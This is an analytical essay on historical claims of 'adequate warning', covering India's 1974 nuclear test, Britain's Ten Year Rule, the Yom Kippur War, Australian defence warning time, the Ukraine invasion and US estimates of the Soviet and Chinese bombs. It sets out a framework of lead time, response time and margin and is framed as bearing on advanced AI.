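# How Well "We Will See It Coming" Claims Have Held Up, and What That Means for Advanced AI

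## What a promise of adequate warning asserts, and how to score it

A claim of adequate warning means that people will notice a danger early enough to do something effective about it. Governments have relied on such claims when planning for war, epidemics, bank failures and computer intrusions, and officials, developers and critics now argue over the same claim about advanced AI. Expensive precautions can wait if warning is sure to come, but otherwise waiting may use up the only time there was to act.

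Most claims of this kind are too vague to check, but in October 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for ministers, made one that looks precise. The committee thought it unlikely that India had begun a nuclear weapons programme, or would begin one within five years unless it expected a large Chinese attack. It also said policymakers could expect six months' notice of a test in the atmosphere and "much longer" notice of a full-scale test underground. India set off its first nuclear device, underground, on 18 May 1974. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) reports from archival records that neither British nor American intelligence gave such a warning.

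This may not count as a broken promise, because the committee had attached a caveat. If India wanted only to demonstrate that it could detonate a device, the JIC wrote, it could do so "at short notice" and probably hide the preparations for some time. India described the 1974 test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and did not turn the device into a deliverable warhead in the years that followed. So the test arguably fell under the caveat, as Bollfrass allows, and on that reading the promise was never tested. But a country's first nuclear explosion always demonstrates that it can detonate a device. The caveat therefore covered the test that ministers were most likely to face first, and it was no help to a minister who remembered only "six months".

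The JIC's other statements are no easier to score. Early in 1969 it forecast that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India's nuclear test came five years and four months later, so the forecast was literally right. In December 1973 the JIC wrote that India might develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, which would imply an ability to make military ones. India did so five months later, but the JIC had given no date.

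### Lead time, response time and margin

Some of this confusion goes away once the quantities have names. Lead time is the time between a warning reaching people who can act and the harm itself. Response time is the time those people need to decide on a protective measure and put it into effect. The margin is what remains:

margin = lead time − response time

A warning is adequate only if the margin is positive, meaning that the lead time is longer than the time needed to respond. Six months' notice is enough for a government that needs four months but not for one that needs nine. The JIC promised six months' notice but did not specify what Britain would do in that time or how long its response would take.

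Practitioners in other fields include the response in their definition of warning. *Early warning system*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), describes a system that enables people "to take timely action", and the official checklist that IISD (2018) summarised ends with preparedness and response capabilities. Proctor (2024), which proposes a theory of warning for intelligence services, likewise treats warning as communication meant to prompt and enable an informed response.

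Lead time starts when a warning reaches someone who can act, which may be long after the first sign of trouble. Secret sources told American intelligence about a coming Indian nuclear test in early 1972, about 28 months before it happened, but no warning followed, so the lead time was zero.

The end point of the lead time also needs to be chosen carefully. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, takes from the political scientist James Wirtz the idea of a critical point after which a warning loses its value, because defences take time to mobilise. When the last messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December 1941, it may already have been too late for effective military action. For new technologies, the critical point may fall well before any harm. Langan-Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, argue that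 once a technology is released, it may be too late to shape its uses or prepare for its effects. Where that is so, the useful lead time ends at release.

Anyone scoring a warning also has to say which harm they mean. Nobody warned of India's nuclear test in 1974. But if the harm was an Indian arsenal, the test was itself the warning, and it came roughly sixteen years ahead. Bollfrass dates India's decision to build an arsenal to 1989 and its ability to deliver weapons to about 1990.

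### The five premises

A claim of adequate warning is really five claims joined by "and":

1. The danger leaves traces beforehand.
2. Someone able to detect those traces is looking.
3. The people who see the traces read them correctly.
4. The warning reaches people who can act, and moves them to act.
5. Enough time is left for the action to work.

Intelligence scholars use similar chains. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes Thomas Mahnken's, which has four links: agencies collect or miss evidence of an enemy's action, analysts interpret it well or badly, decision-makers respond or do not, and the response is right or wrong. This chain assumes that the enemy's action can be observed, and it leaves out time. A promise of adequate warning needs a separate premise for each, because some dangers may leave no usable trace and a correct, believed warning can still come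 too late for an adequate response.

The premises can fail separately, and the American side of the Indian case is documented well enough to examine them one at a time. Most of the evidence is in *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified papers from the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University.

Officials disagreed in advance about whether preparations for an Indian nuclear test would leave traces. The State Department's intelligence bureau warned in January 1972 that India could test in an abandoned mine and that an effort to conceal the preparations "may well succeed". Canadian officials believed that March that India could not go ahead "without revealing some indication of their intentions", and they turned out to be right. John Pinajian, the US Atomic Energy Commission's representative in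 India, could not get access to key people and facilities in the Indian nuclear establishment, and one of the people keeping him out was a leader of the secret test project. The American consulate in Bombay passed on his suspicions in April 1973.

It did little good because hardly anyone was looking. The Intelligence Community Staff's official post-mortem, *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), blamed the low priority given to the Indian programme. Analysis and reporting on the programme declined in the 20 months before the explosion. Analysts requested satellite photographs but did not ask the photo interpreters to examine them.

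Officials also misread the evidence they had. In August 1972 a special estimate put the chances of a test in the next several years at "roughly even". In January 1974 the embassy in New Delhi judged an early test less likely than in previous years because India's economy was in trouble. A Japanese diplomat had told the Americans in June 1972 that India had decided to test and would do so in the Thar Desert, where the test did take place, but officials discounted the report because it did not represent his ministry's view. These judgments rested on an assumption, which Bollfrass finds in American, British and West German assessments, that India would not use foreign-supplied nuclear technology for an explosion, having agreed to restrict it to peaceful purposes. But India had said openly that a "peaceful" explosion would break no agreement, and the plutonium it used came from a reactor that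 Canada had supplied.

In September 1972, a study of ways to avert or delay a test went to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, who could have acted on it, but it languished on his desk. Within the agencies, intelligence collectors assumed that "the other guy" was responsible for finding hard evidence.

The premise about time was never tested, but British and American analysts disagreed about it. The JIC expected at least six months' notice of a full-scale test, while the American estimate of August 1972 allowed anything from "a few days to a year" between a decision to test and the explosion. If a few days was right, even an immediate report from a spy in the prime minister's office might have left no time to respond.

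### What five good links are worth

Suppose each premise holds 90% of the time. If they are independent, all five hold together with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

So a chain of five steps that each work 90% of the time delivers an adequate warning only 59% of the time. If each step works 80% of the time, the chain works 33% of the time. For the whole chain to reach 90%, each step must work about 98% of the time. A confident argument for one premise, usually that the danger will leave traces, therefore supports the whole claim much less than it seems to.

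Independence is a strong assumption, and whether the 59% figure needs it depends on what "90%" means. If each step works 90% of the time *given that the earlier ones have worked*, 59% is exact without assuming independence. If each step works 90% of the time taken alone, the chance that all five work can be anywhere from 50%, when no two steps ever fail together, to 90%, when all five always fail together.

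Real chains show both tendencies. In Washington, low priority spoiled the looking, the reading and the acting at once. Such clustered failures raise the joint figure above 59%, but they also make the chain hard to repair one link at a time. Better satellites in 1974 would have produced more photographs, but nobody would have examined them. Accuracy and time show the opposite tendency, since improving one can worsen the other. Ikani points out that hurrying a warning to decision-makers can reduce its accuracy by shortening the analysis. Analysts who wait until the evidence is clear, however, use up the lead time.

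A second chain helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Two independent chains, each with a 59% chance of working, give an 83% chance that at least one works. Britain, the United States and West Germany all assessed India's programme, but their assessments were not fully independent because all three relied on the assumption about peaceful-use agreements. British analysts had at one point accepted that India might evade the controls at the Canadian reactors, but they cut that judgment before sharing the paper with their allies.

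### Five outcomes

When the harm has come, or failed to come, a case falls under one of five headings.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Warned in time | A warning reached people who could act, with a positive margin, and they used it |
| Warned too late | A warning reached them, but the margin was zero or negative |
| Warning unused | The margin was positive and they did not act |
| No warning | The harm came and no warning had reached anyone who could act |
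| False alarm | A warning came and the harm did not follow |

A warning that comes too late is a miss, and so is no warning at all. Failing to act on a timely warning is a different kind of failure, because better detection would not have prevented it.

India's nuclear program provides examples of several of these outcomes. In late 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, American agencies detected preparations for a test at Pokharan, the 1974 site. The warning came in time: the United States applied pressure and India held off, as the National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006) recounts. In May 1998 India did test, and Washington again had no warning. Some reports from early 1972 predicted a test that same month, and a government warning based on them would have been a false alarm.

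The same warning can succeed with some recipients and fail with others. American and British intelligence services warned their governments of a Russian attack on Ukraine three months before the invasion of February 2022. France and Germany did not believe the warning, Copple notes, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the Russians invaded and had to leave overland. Ikani applies a lenient standard, scoring the American case as a full success because decision-makers received the warning, understood it and considered what to do, even though the invasion went ahead. By the test of margin, the score again depends on which harm is considered, because the warning did not prevent the invasion but did give Washington time to prepare for it.

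The hardest distinction to draw is between a successful warning and a false alarm. If a warning leads people to avert the harm, it looks mistaken from outside. Ikani quotes an earlier writer on the paradox that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms". Telling the two apart requires separate evidence that the danger was real and that the response stopped it. The satellite discovery and the American pressure that followed provide some evidence of this for the 1995 case. Often there is none, and the case should be scored "unknown".

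A warning can also be timely even when the forecast was wrong. In September 1962, American intelligence issued an estimate on Cuba. *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (Abbot Smith, 1969) concedes that the estimate left the clear impression that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles there. The Soviet Union was already doing so, but the United States found the missiles before they became operational and had time to act.

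*Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* cites Richard Betts's definition of surprise, in which a victim fails to appreciate "whether, when, where, or how" an attack will come. For dangers in general, the useful questions are whether the harm will come, when, and what kind it will be. American analysts suggested in 1965 that India might present an underground test as peaceful, so they had identified the kind of event nine years before the 1974 test. But they were evenly split by 1972 on whether India would test, and they missed the date entirely. Knowing the kind of harm without the date still allows standing precautions, such as tighter terms on reactor sales, but it gives nobody a reason to act in any particular month.

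### Hindsight, famous failures and full counts

Hindsight is one of two biases that affect any collection of such cases. In July 1974, when the post-mortem staff already knew that India had tested, they argued that analysts should have put the odds in their 1972 estimate at 60-40 in favour of a decision to test, instead of even. George Perkovich, a specialist on the Indian programme, conjectures that the prime minister approved the final preparations in September 1972, a month after the estimate, although work on the components had begun that spring. "Roughly even" is a defensible estimate for a decision that the prime minister may not yet have made. Hindsight also makes the rumours of early 1972 seem more important, since hardly anyone would remember them if India had never tested.

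The other bias is that failures become better known than successes. Smith complained that an important estimate gets more attention when it turns out wrong than when it turns out right, and that senior readers judge the whole output by two or three papers. Successes are also more likely to stay secret. The National Security Archive put the missed tests of 1974 and 1998 in its headline, but gave the 1995 detection only part of a sentence in the introduction. According to the same introduction, India came close to testing on "several occasions" before 1998. Unless we know how many of those American intelligence detected, we can infer very little from two famous misses about how often warning fails.

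These biases push in opposite directions. Hindsight makes the traces of past dangers look clearer than they were, which encourages the hope that people will see the next one coming. Because failures become famous, warning looks rarer than it is.

Studies that count every forecast of a stated kind deserve more weight than anecdotes because they include routine successes as well as disasters, and so provide the total needed to calculate a success rate. Such counts must also include false alarms, since anyone can avoid misses by warning constantly. Smith once tried to compute a score for American intelligence estimates and gave up. There were at least 25,000 judgments to check, and most were too easy to deserve credit. Many depended on conditions that never arose, and some forecasts may have failed because the government acted on them. These are good objections to a single overall average, but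 they are weaker against a narrow count with a rule for what to include. Bollfrass examined two nuclear programmes and included only full assessments that three countries' intelligence services had presented to senior decision-makers. Clear overestimates were a minority of the judgments, contrary to the agencies' reputation for inflating threats.

Even a count like that depends on what the archives have released, and it may contain only a few real tests if the harm is rare. A success rate also doesn't identify which premise failed. Finding that out requires reading the case histories with both biases in mind.

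## Defence plans that relied on a promised warning time

Assumptions about warning time shape defence budgets, because a government keeps its forces small when it expects to see a threat early enough to build them up. The Australian Department of Defence's *2020 Defence Strategic Update* (2020) defines warning time as a country's estimate of how long an adversary would need to launch a major attack once the adversary's intent is clear. This estimate is made in advance and may differ from the lead time, which is the time the government actually has.

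Assuming a long warning time can also lengthen the time a government needs to respond. A government that expects ten years' notice can disband units, let shipyards close and stop planning for large operations, since it would have ten years to restore them. Restoring them may then take the full ten years. In that case there is no time to spare even if the warning comes exactly as promised, and each month that ministers spend doubting the warning or arguing over the cost makes the rebuilding finish a month late.

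### Britain's Ten Year Rule

On 15 August 1919, nine months after the armistice, Britain's War Cabinet told the armed services to plan their budgets as though the Empire would fight no "great war" for ten years. The services were also to assume that no expeditionary force would be needed for such a war, according to the fuller wording in International School History's *The Ten Year Rule*. Three days later the prime minister, David Lloyd George, defended cuts in the House of Commons and recalled the Duke of Wellington's advice, after Napoleon's defeat, that Britain need fear no foe "for a generation" (Hansard, 1919).

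The original instruction was a forecast of ten years without a great war and included no promise of warning. In March 1923 the prime minister confirmed that the ten years still ran from 1919, which left a little over six (Hansard 1923). By February 1924 a new government had seen no need to revise the instruction (Hansard 1924). In 1928 Winston Churchill, as Chancellor of the Exchequer, persuaded the Cabinet to keep moving the starting date forward, so that a great war was always assumed to be at least ten years away unless ministers formally decided otherwise. This turned the forecast into a claim of adequate warning, because it was safe only if ministers would notice a war coming and cancel the rule ten years ahead.

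Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected in the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet. He argued that nobody could say at any given moment that war was impossible for the next ten years, and that it was "most dangerous" to suggest that Britain could be nine and a half years away from preparedness.

Military spending fell by three-quarters or more between 1919-20 and 1921-22, but Britain was demobilising after a world war, and historians now think the rule had little influence on the services before about 1924. Its effect on planning is clearer. *Between the Wars*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's war economy, describes how the Chiefs of Staff could not say what kind of war to prepare for, because the Cabinet had told them not to expect one. In 1928 the officials responsible for wartime supply asked whether the fighting would take place in mountains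 or on level ground, and in a hot or cold climate. The Committee of Imperial Defence could not tell them. Without that guidance nobody could work out how much material, plant and labour a war would need, so the rule was also lengthening the time Britain would take to respond, and this delay did not appear in any budget.

By April 1931 the head of the navy was reporting that no port in the Empire was "adequately defended". The prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, wanted to drop the rule that year, but his foreign secretary talked him out of it. The Cabinet abandoned it on 23 March 1932, after Japan's attacks on Manchuria and Shanghai, but said this did not justify increasing defence spending without regard to the economic crisis.

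Rearmament was slow to follow. A committee to list the worst deficiencies began work only in November 1933, according to an official review of 1935 excerpted in The National Archives' *Slowness of rearmament*. The air minister's programme for 1934 was to form two new squadrons for home defence and rebuild two that existed only on paper. He told colleagues that training people, buying land for aerodromes and putting up buildings would take "some years". According to *Between the Wars*, preparation changed from leisurely to urgent in about 1935. The army waited longest. Gibbs's *Grand Strategy*, the official history of rearmament, dates both conscription and the acceptance of a Continental role for the army to 1939.

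Britain went to war on 3 September 1939, so the promise of ten years without a great war was correct if made on or before 3 September 1929. After that date it was false, but the rule stayed in force for another two and a half years. Better intelligence could hardly have corrected the error in 1929, because there were no traces of the danger to find yet. Hitler did not take power until January 1933, less than seven years before the war.

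The Cabinet cancelled the rule almost seven and a half years before Britain went to war, but preparations were not urgent for about the first three of those years. Britain's fighters and radar were ready by the summer of 1940, when they won the Battle of Britain, but its army was not ready for the campaign in France that spring. In a speech on warning time, the chief of the Australian Army (2026) observed that the British found it far harder to rebuild a military than to reduce it. The outcome for the British army was "warned too late". The assumption that there would be enough time to prepare proved wrong, and ministers made the shortage worse by acting slowly on a warning they had accepted.

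### Israel in October 1973

Israel's defence plan depended on at least two days' warning, the time needed to call up the reservists who made up about 80% of its army and get them to the fronts. In 1972 the Directorate of Military Intelligence (DMI) promised in writing that it could almost certainly give five or six days, according to Brookings' *Enigma*, a history of the failure by a former intelligence officer. On paper, that left a margin of three or four days.

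The confidence behind the promise came from a theory about the enemy, which Israelis called the *kontzeptziya*, or concept. Part of the theory came from an excellent spy, Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Gamal Abdel Nasser. Marwan told Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that President Anwar Sadat would not attack until he had Arab allies and the Soviet Union had given him long-range bombers and Scud missiles to counter the Israeli air force. Israeli analysts went further, reasoning that the Arabs would not start a war for years because they would lose it.

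After April 1973 Marwan told Mossad that Sadat had changed his mind about what he needed, and now thought Soviet anti-aircraft missiles would give his army enough cover to cross the Suez Canal and advance five miles into Sinai. The Soviet Union supplied Scuds in August. In early September Marwan reported that Sadat had told the Saudi king war would come "soon, very soon". But in April Marwan had warned of a war in mid-May. The DMI had correctly thought that very unlikely, and Marwan's mistake strengthened the analysts' faith in their theory.

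On the evening of 25 September King Hussein of Jordan, whose country was officially at war with Israel, flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv to see the prime minister, Golda Meir. What he told her is still in dispute. Israeli newspapers claimed in 1993 that he had explicitly warned of an attack, while the king maintained that he had known nothing of the war until it began. According to accounts published since his death and used by Brookings, he told Meir that a very sensitive source had reported the Syrian army in "pre-jump positions". When she asked whether Egypt would join in, he said he thought so. He gave no date, and Egypt and Syria had probably not settled on one.

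Meir telephoned her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, around midnight. The next day the head of the DMI, Eli Zeira, and his deputy Aryeh Shalev dismissed the warning as vague and probably guesswork. Lieutenant Colonel Zusia Keniezer, who ran the DMI's Jordan desk and had listened to the meeting through an earphone, told Shalev that the king meant there was going to be a war with Egypt and Syria. Shalev called him an alarmist. Dayan also thought war unlikely, but he visited the Golan Heights and sent part of an armoured brigade there. The rest followed on 5 October, and the full brigade doubled the number of Israeli tanks on the Syrian front.

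Over the following ten days the analysts found an innocent explanation for almost everything they saw. They accepted that Egypt's build-up along the canal was an exercise, as the Egyptian press had announced. Most of the Egyptian army believed it too. Of 18 colonels Israel later captured, only four had known on 4 October that war was coming. By 3 October Syria had 850 tanks in forward positions, up from 250 during the May scare, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two. Shalev put this down to Syrian fear of an Israeli attack, after Israel had shot down 13 Syrian aircraft in September. Meir shook his hand and thanked him for calming her.

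On 5 October Soviet planes began evacuating the families of Soviet diplomats and advisers from Egypt and Syria. Israel intercepted a call in which Iraq's ambassador in Moscow explained that the Soviets expected an Egyptian-Syrian attack. The DMI responded with a 43-paragraph appraisal that still rated the probability of war as low. The exercise and the Syrian fears were each believable as explanations, but they required separate causes and did not explain the evacuation, whereas a joint attack accounted for all the evidence.

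Marwan sent Mossad the code word for war in the early hours of 5 October, but he did not meet its chief, Zvi Zamir, in London until late that evening. Zamir phoned Israel at 3:40 a.m. on 6 October to say that war would probably start at 6 p.m. Dayan heard just before 6 a.m., and the attack began at about 2 p.m. That left roughly eight hours to respond, about 40 hours less than the two days Israel needed.

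The chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on high alert on 5 October despite the DMI's estimate. According to *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, this was far from enough, partly because Elazar and Dayan misjudged the risk that the regulars could not hold until the reserves arrived. Meir and Dayan also rejected a pre-emptive air strike because they feared it would hurt Israel diplomatically. On the Golan, 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones, and along the canal about 450 soldiers held the forts against five Egyptian divisions. The war killed 2,656 Israelis.

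The DMI's promise ended as "warned too late". Hussein's warning is better scored as "warning unused", because it reached the prime minister eleven days before the attack and Israel needed two days' notice. Acting on it would still have been costly, since it gave no date and Israel might have had to keep its reservists mobilised for weeks. There were many signs of the danger and Israel was collecting them, although Zeira chose not to switch on some of its most sensitive listening systems. The third premise, correct reading, failed, and the misreading then used up the time. No second chain made up for it. Mossad had no authority to challenge the DMI's estimates, and the American defense secretary, James Schlesinger, later summed up his own government's attitude as "the Israelis know best".

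### Australia's ten-year assumption

Australian planners based their warning time on the military build-up an attacker would need, which they expected to be able to observe. In official guidance from the early 1970s onwards, they reasoned that no country in the region had the ships, aircraft and transportable forces to sustain a major assault on Australia, and that acquiring them would take many years and be impossible to hide. *Deterrence through denial* (Dibb and Brabin-Smith, 2021) explains that Australia could therefore keep a small "core force" and expand it when intelligence assessments showed that its circumstances were worsening. Paul Dibb wrote the 1986 review that put the warning time at ten years or more. Planners had acknowledged in secret guidance from 1983 that the approach relied on the government acting on a warning, and was "not without risks".

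This was a better design than the Ten Year Rule because it named an indicator and explained why the indicator would move slowly. It still produced a force that would need a long time to get ready. Dibb and Brabin-Smith defend the policy as right for its time, but they concede in The Strategist's *Why defence warning time requires urgent attention* that it left Australia with a modest peacetime force at low readiness, with little capacity for sustained operations.

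As late as 2016, an Australian defence white paper implied that no major attack was likely for twenty years. The Australian Department of Defence dropped the ten-year assumption in 2020, citing coercion already under way and how quickly other countries could now deploy their growing forces. The department's next review, *National Defence* (2023), still considered an invasion only a remote possibility. But an enemy with long-range missiles and cyber weapons could now do serious damage without invading, or could attack the trade routes on which Australia depends. The ten years had been an estimate of how long a country would take to build an invasion force, and these attacks did not require one. The reviewers replaced the single figure with three planning periods, the first running only to 2025.

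The indicator had also changed, from military forces to intentions. Dibb and Brabin-Smith argue that China already has the forces to threaten Australia, so only its intentions would need to change, and these can change much faster than a country can build a navy. Intentions are also much harder to observe. The Strategist's *Australia needs a national centre for strategic warning intelligence* puts the remaining warning time at zero, whereas Dibb and Brabin-Smith still expect some warning, though it may be short and ambiguous.

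Some critics say that Australia got its ten years and wasted them. In the trade press, Defence Connect's *Did we really 'lose' our 10-year warning time?* says "We squandered it". Mike Pezzullo, who became the defence department's deputy secretary for strategy in 2006, writes in The Strategist's *The long arc of Australian defence strategy* (2024) that officials began to see worrying signs in about 2006, and that the 2009 white paper responded with a plan for a larger force by 2030. Kim Beazley, a former defence minister, writes in The Strategist's *Australia's defence budget before and after the 2009 white paper* (2025) that the government set that plan aside after Kevin Rudd lost office as prime minister in 2010. He cites Pezzullo's estimate that the plan would have meant spending A$85-90 billion in 2025-26, instead of A$59 billion.

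Eleven years passed between the 2009 white paper and the 2020 update, so on this account the warning was about as long as promised. Hindsight may make the signs of 2006 look clearer than they were, but the 2009 plan was published before the outcome was known. The harder objection is that the judgment was still unsettled, so the government had not simply ignored it. Beazley recalls that Canberra and Washington both thought diplomacy could handle China's rise, and the official view was still relaxed in the 2016 white paper.

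The case is still undecided because no attack has come. The evidence so far suggests that there were signs of the danger and that some officials read them correctly by 2009, but the fourth premise failed because those officials did not persuade the government to fund a response. The forces now on order may still arrive too late. Laird (2026), in *Ten Months, Not Ten Years*, reports Pezzullo's view that the current strategy will produce a force for 2036, and his estimate that there is about a 10% chance of China using force against Taiwan, with the best opportunity in early 2027. The 2009 warning would count as unused if Australia were drawn into such a war, but historians may decide that it was a false alarm if China never attacks.

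### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In 2022 American and British analysts correctly judged the purpose of a visible military build-up, which Israel's analysts had failed to do. By the end of 2021 Russia had massed around 100,000 troops near Ukraine, where commercial satellites could photograph them, but people disagreed about their purpose. The American and British governments concluded that Russia was preparing to invade and, unusually, published much of their intelligence. In January 2022 Britain accused Moscow of planning to install a friendly leader in Kyiv. In early February American officials described a Russian plan to film a faked attack as a pretext for war. On 18 February President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. Russia invaded six days later.

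France and Germany did not believe the warning. The head of the French armed forces said afterwards that French intelligence had expected the enormous cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. Israeli analysts had reasoned similarly about Egypt and Syria. In both cases the analysts were largely right that a war would go badly for the attackers, but wrong to infer that the attackers would not start one.

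Ukraine's government was doubtful too, at least in public. In late January President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. Ukraine began calling up reservists only in the last two days before the invasion and ordered a general mobilisation the day it began.

Others used the warning time better. Britain began flying anti-tank missiles to Ukraine in mid-January, and the United States sent more weapons and prepared sanctions with its allies. Shortly before the attack, Ukrainian commanders moved many aircraft and air-defence units, helping them survive the first strikes.

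The British and American governments were "warned in time" for the responses they had chosen, since shipping missiles takes weeks and they had about three months. More notice alone would not have prevented the invasion, because Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. The French and German governments made little use of the warning, and the Ukrainian government used only part of it. The first three premises held for the Americans and the British, but the fourth held only in some capitals. Late mobilisation was less dangerous for Ukraine than it had been for Israel in 1973, because Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the east since 2014 and had a large standing army that could fight on the first day.

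## Estimates of when a rival would have a new weapon

A capability estimate is a judgment of what a rival could build and by when, while a judgment of intent is about whether the rival will choose to build or use the weapon. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, its forces were in plain view and the argument was about intent. When a weapon does not exist yet, governments also have to estimate capability, and they rely on the estimated date to judge how much warning they will have. For example, if analysts estimate that a rival is five years from its first atomic bomb, ministers will think they have five years to build defences or negotiate. They may not find out that the rival needed only one year until it detonates one.

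### The Soviet atomic bomb

The first American estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb was one paragraph in a wider report on Soviet weapons, written in October 1946 by an office that soon became part of the new CIA. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) follows the estimate from that report until just before the first Soviet test.

| When written | Earliest date | Most probable date |
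|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. Steury writes that the projections had become "more precise but less accurate". The 1946 range began only four months after the test, but the single date the CIA settled on in 1948 was nearly four years too late.

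The CIA had learned very little that could justify the added precision. In its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Harry Truman, the agency admitted that it could not determine how far the project had got and that its earlier figures for Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. It therefore raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets would have in 1955, but it still expected the first one in 1953.

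Analysts repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, according to Burr (2009). The following month the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the agency had made an "error of a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, which his memorandum had called only "remotely possible". The committee's chairman then read the mid-1953 date aloud. When an estimate gives two dates, its author can defend whichever turns out closer, so anyone scoring it should decide beforehand which one counts.

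### Uranium and America's own timetable

The analysts had hoped to follow Soviet progress through scientific papers and spies, but Soviet secrecy made this almost impossible. Instead, they based their estimates on how much uranium the Soviets had and how long the same work had taken the United States.

The June 1947 estimate shows how the timetable worked. The analysts judged that the Soviets had, at best, a very small pilot reactor like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months later, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

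The analysts' timetable had about the right pace but the wrong starting date. Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, reports in the memoir *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the first Soviet reactor started up on Christmas Day 1946. Counting 31 months from then gives late July 1949, about five weeks before the test. Steury argues that American experience was a poor guide because the Soviets had spies' reports, captured German scientists and the certainty that a bomb could work. Poorer ore may have offset these advantages, and a single close match could be luck. But the timetable would have given a good earliest date if the analysts had known when the reactor started up.

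The much later "most probable" date came from the belief that the Soviets were short of uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the world's rich ore, which was 50% or more uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. The United States and Britain bought up foreign supplies, and from April 1946 they restricted exports of useful equipment. The analysts took their figures for Soviet reserves from pre-war geological surveys. But by 1946 the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence had no direct evidence of. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee also relied on the supposed shortage when it forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, so its estimate was not much of an independent check.

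### The calcium from Bitterfeld

Indirect evidence suggested that the uranium figures were wrong. In December 1946 an engineer from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, told the Americans that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. Within weeks other sources confirmed that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, distilled to make it exceptionally pure. American firms made only three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses.

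Very pure calcium can be used to make uranium metal for reactors, and the analysts could find no ordinary industry that needed so much of it. In 1947 an agent at Bitterfeld provided papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where German uranium specialists were working. An American laboratory tested samples and found them pure enough for making reactor fuel.

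Steury reports that this much calcium could have produced as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts worked out that this pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, the explosive material in many atomic bombs. They rejected the idea because their estimate of Soviet ore could not support a project of that size. They trusted that estimate, which was a guess, over well-documented calcium shipments. The calcium and ore figures still conflicted in mid-1949, when the calcium stockpile was enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal and the ore estimate allowed a probable 850 tons and a possible 1,320.

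Lowenhaupt blames "hubris". Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly scientists, were used to hard data and uncomfortable with reports from informers. Taking the calcium seriously would have undermined the mid-1953 date, which depended on a shortage, but it would probably not have produced the right date, because the shipments showed how big the programme was and not when the first reactor had started. A clue to the timing came in February 1947, when the Soviets sent Bitterfeld new and more realistic limits on impurities, which they could set because their reactor was running. The analysts thought the new limits came from a smaller experiment, and Lowenhaupt says their dates ran six months late.

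Historians disagree about the deeper cause. *Book Review Roundtable*, by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, discusses a book by Vince Houghton that blames the break-up of America's centralised wartime atomic intelligence. One reviewer instead blames Soviet secrecy, and two others point to the exclusion of outside scientists who might have challenged official assumptions. Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, since the analysts had good evidence from Bitterfeld and set it aside. Low priority also played a part, as it did with India in 1974. The CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb.

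### China's bomb and Sputnik

American analysts did better with China, though they nearly repeated the mistake they had made with the Soviet Union. *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963), published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, shows that in July 1963 they expected China's first nuclear test in late 1964 or 1965 if the programme ran into normal difficulties. China tested on 16 October 1964.

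In August 1964, new aerial photographs convinced U.S. intelligence analysts that a site at Lop Nor, in western China, was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. But the only plutonium source they knew of could not deliver enough for a bomb until about mid-1965. They concluded that, "on balance", the test would come after the end of the year, in an estimate printed in Foreign Relations of the United States (1964). They had given more weight to a calculation about materials than to visible activity. China tested its first bomb that October, using enriched uranium, so the plutonium calculation did not apply.

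This time the government corrected itself before the test. On 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that China might explode a device "in the near future". NZPA-Reuter's *Chinese A-Blast Expected Soon* reported official speculation that it could happen on 1 October, the anniversary of Communist rule. A CIA official sent the agency's deputy director a memorandum, *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (1964), the day before the explosion. Rusk's announcement gave the public 17 days' notice, enough to prepare allies for the news but far too little to build any defence. The outcome was "warned in time" for the limited purpose of avoiding a shock.

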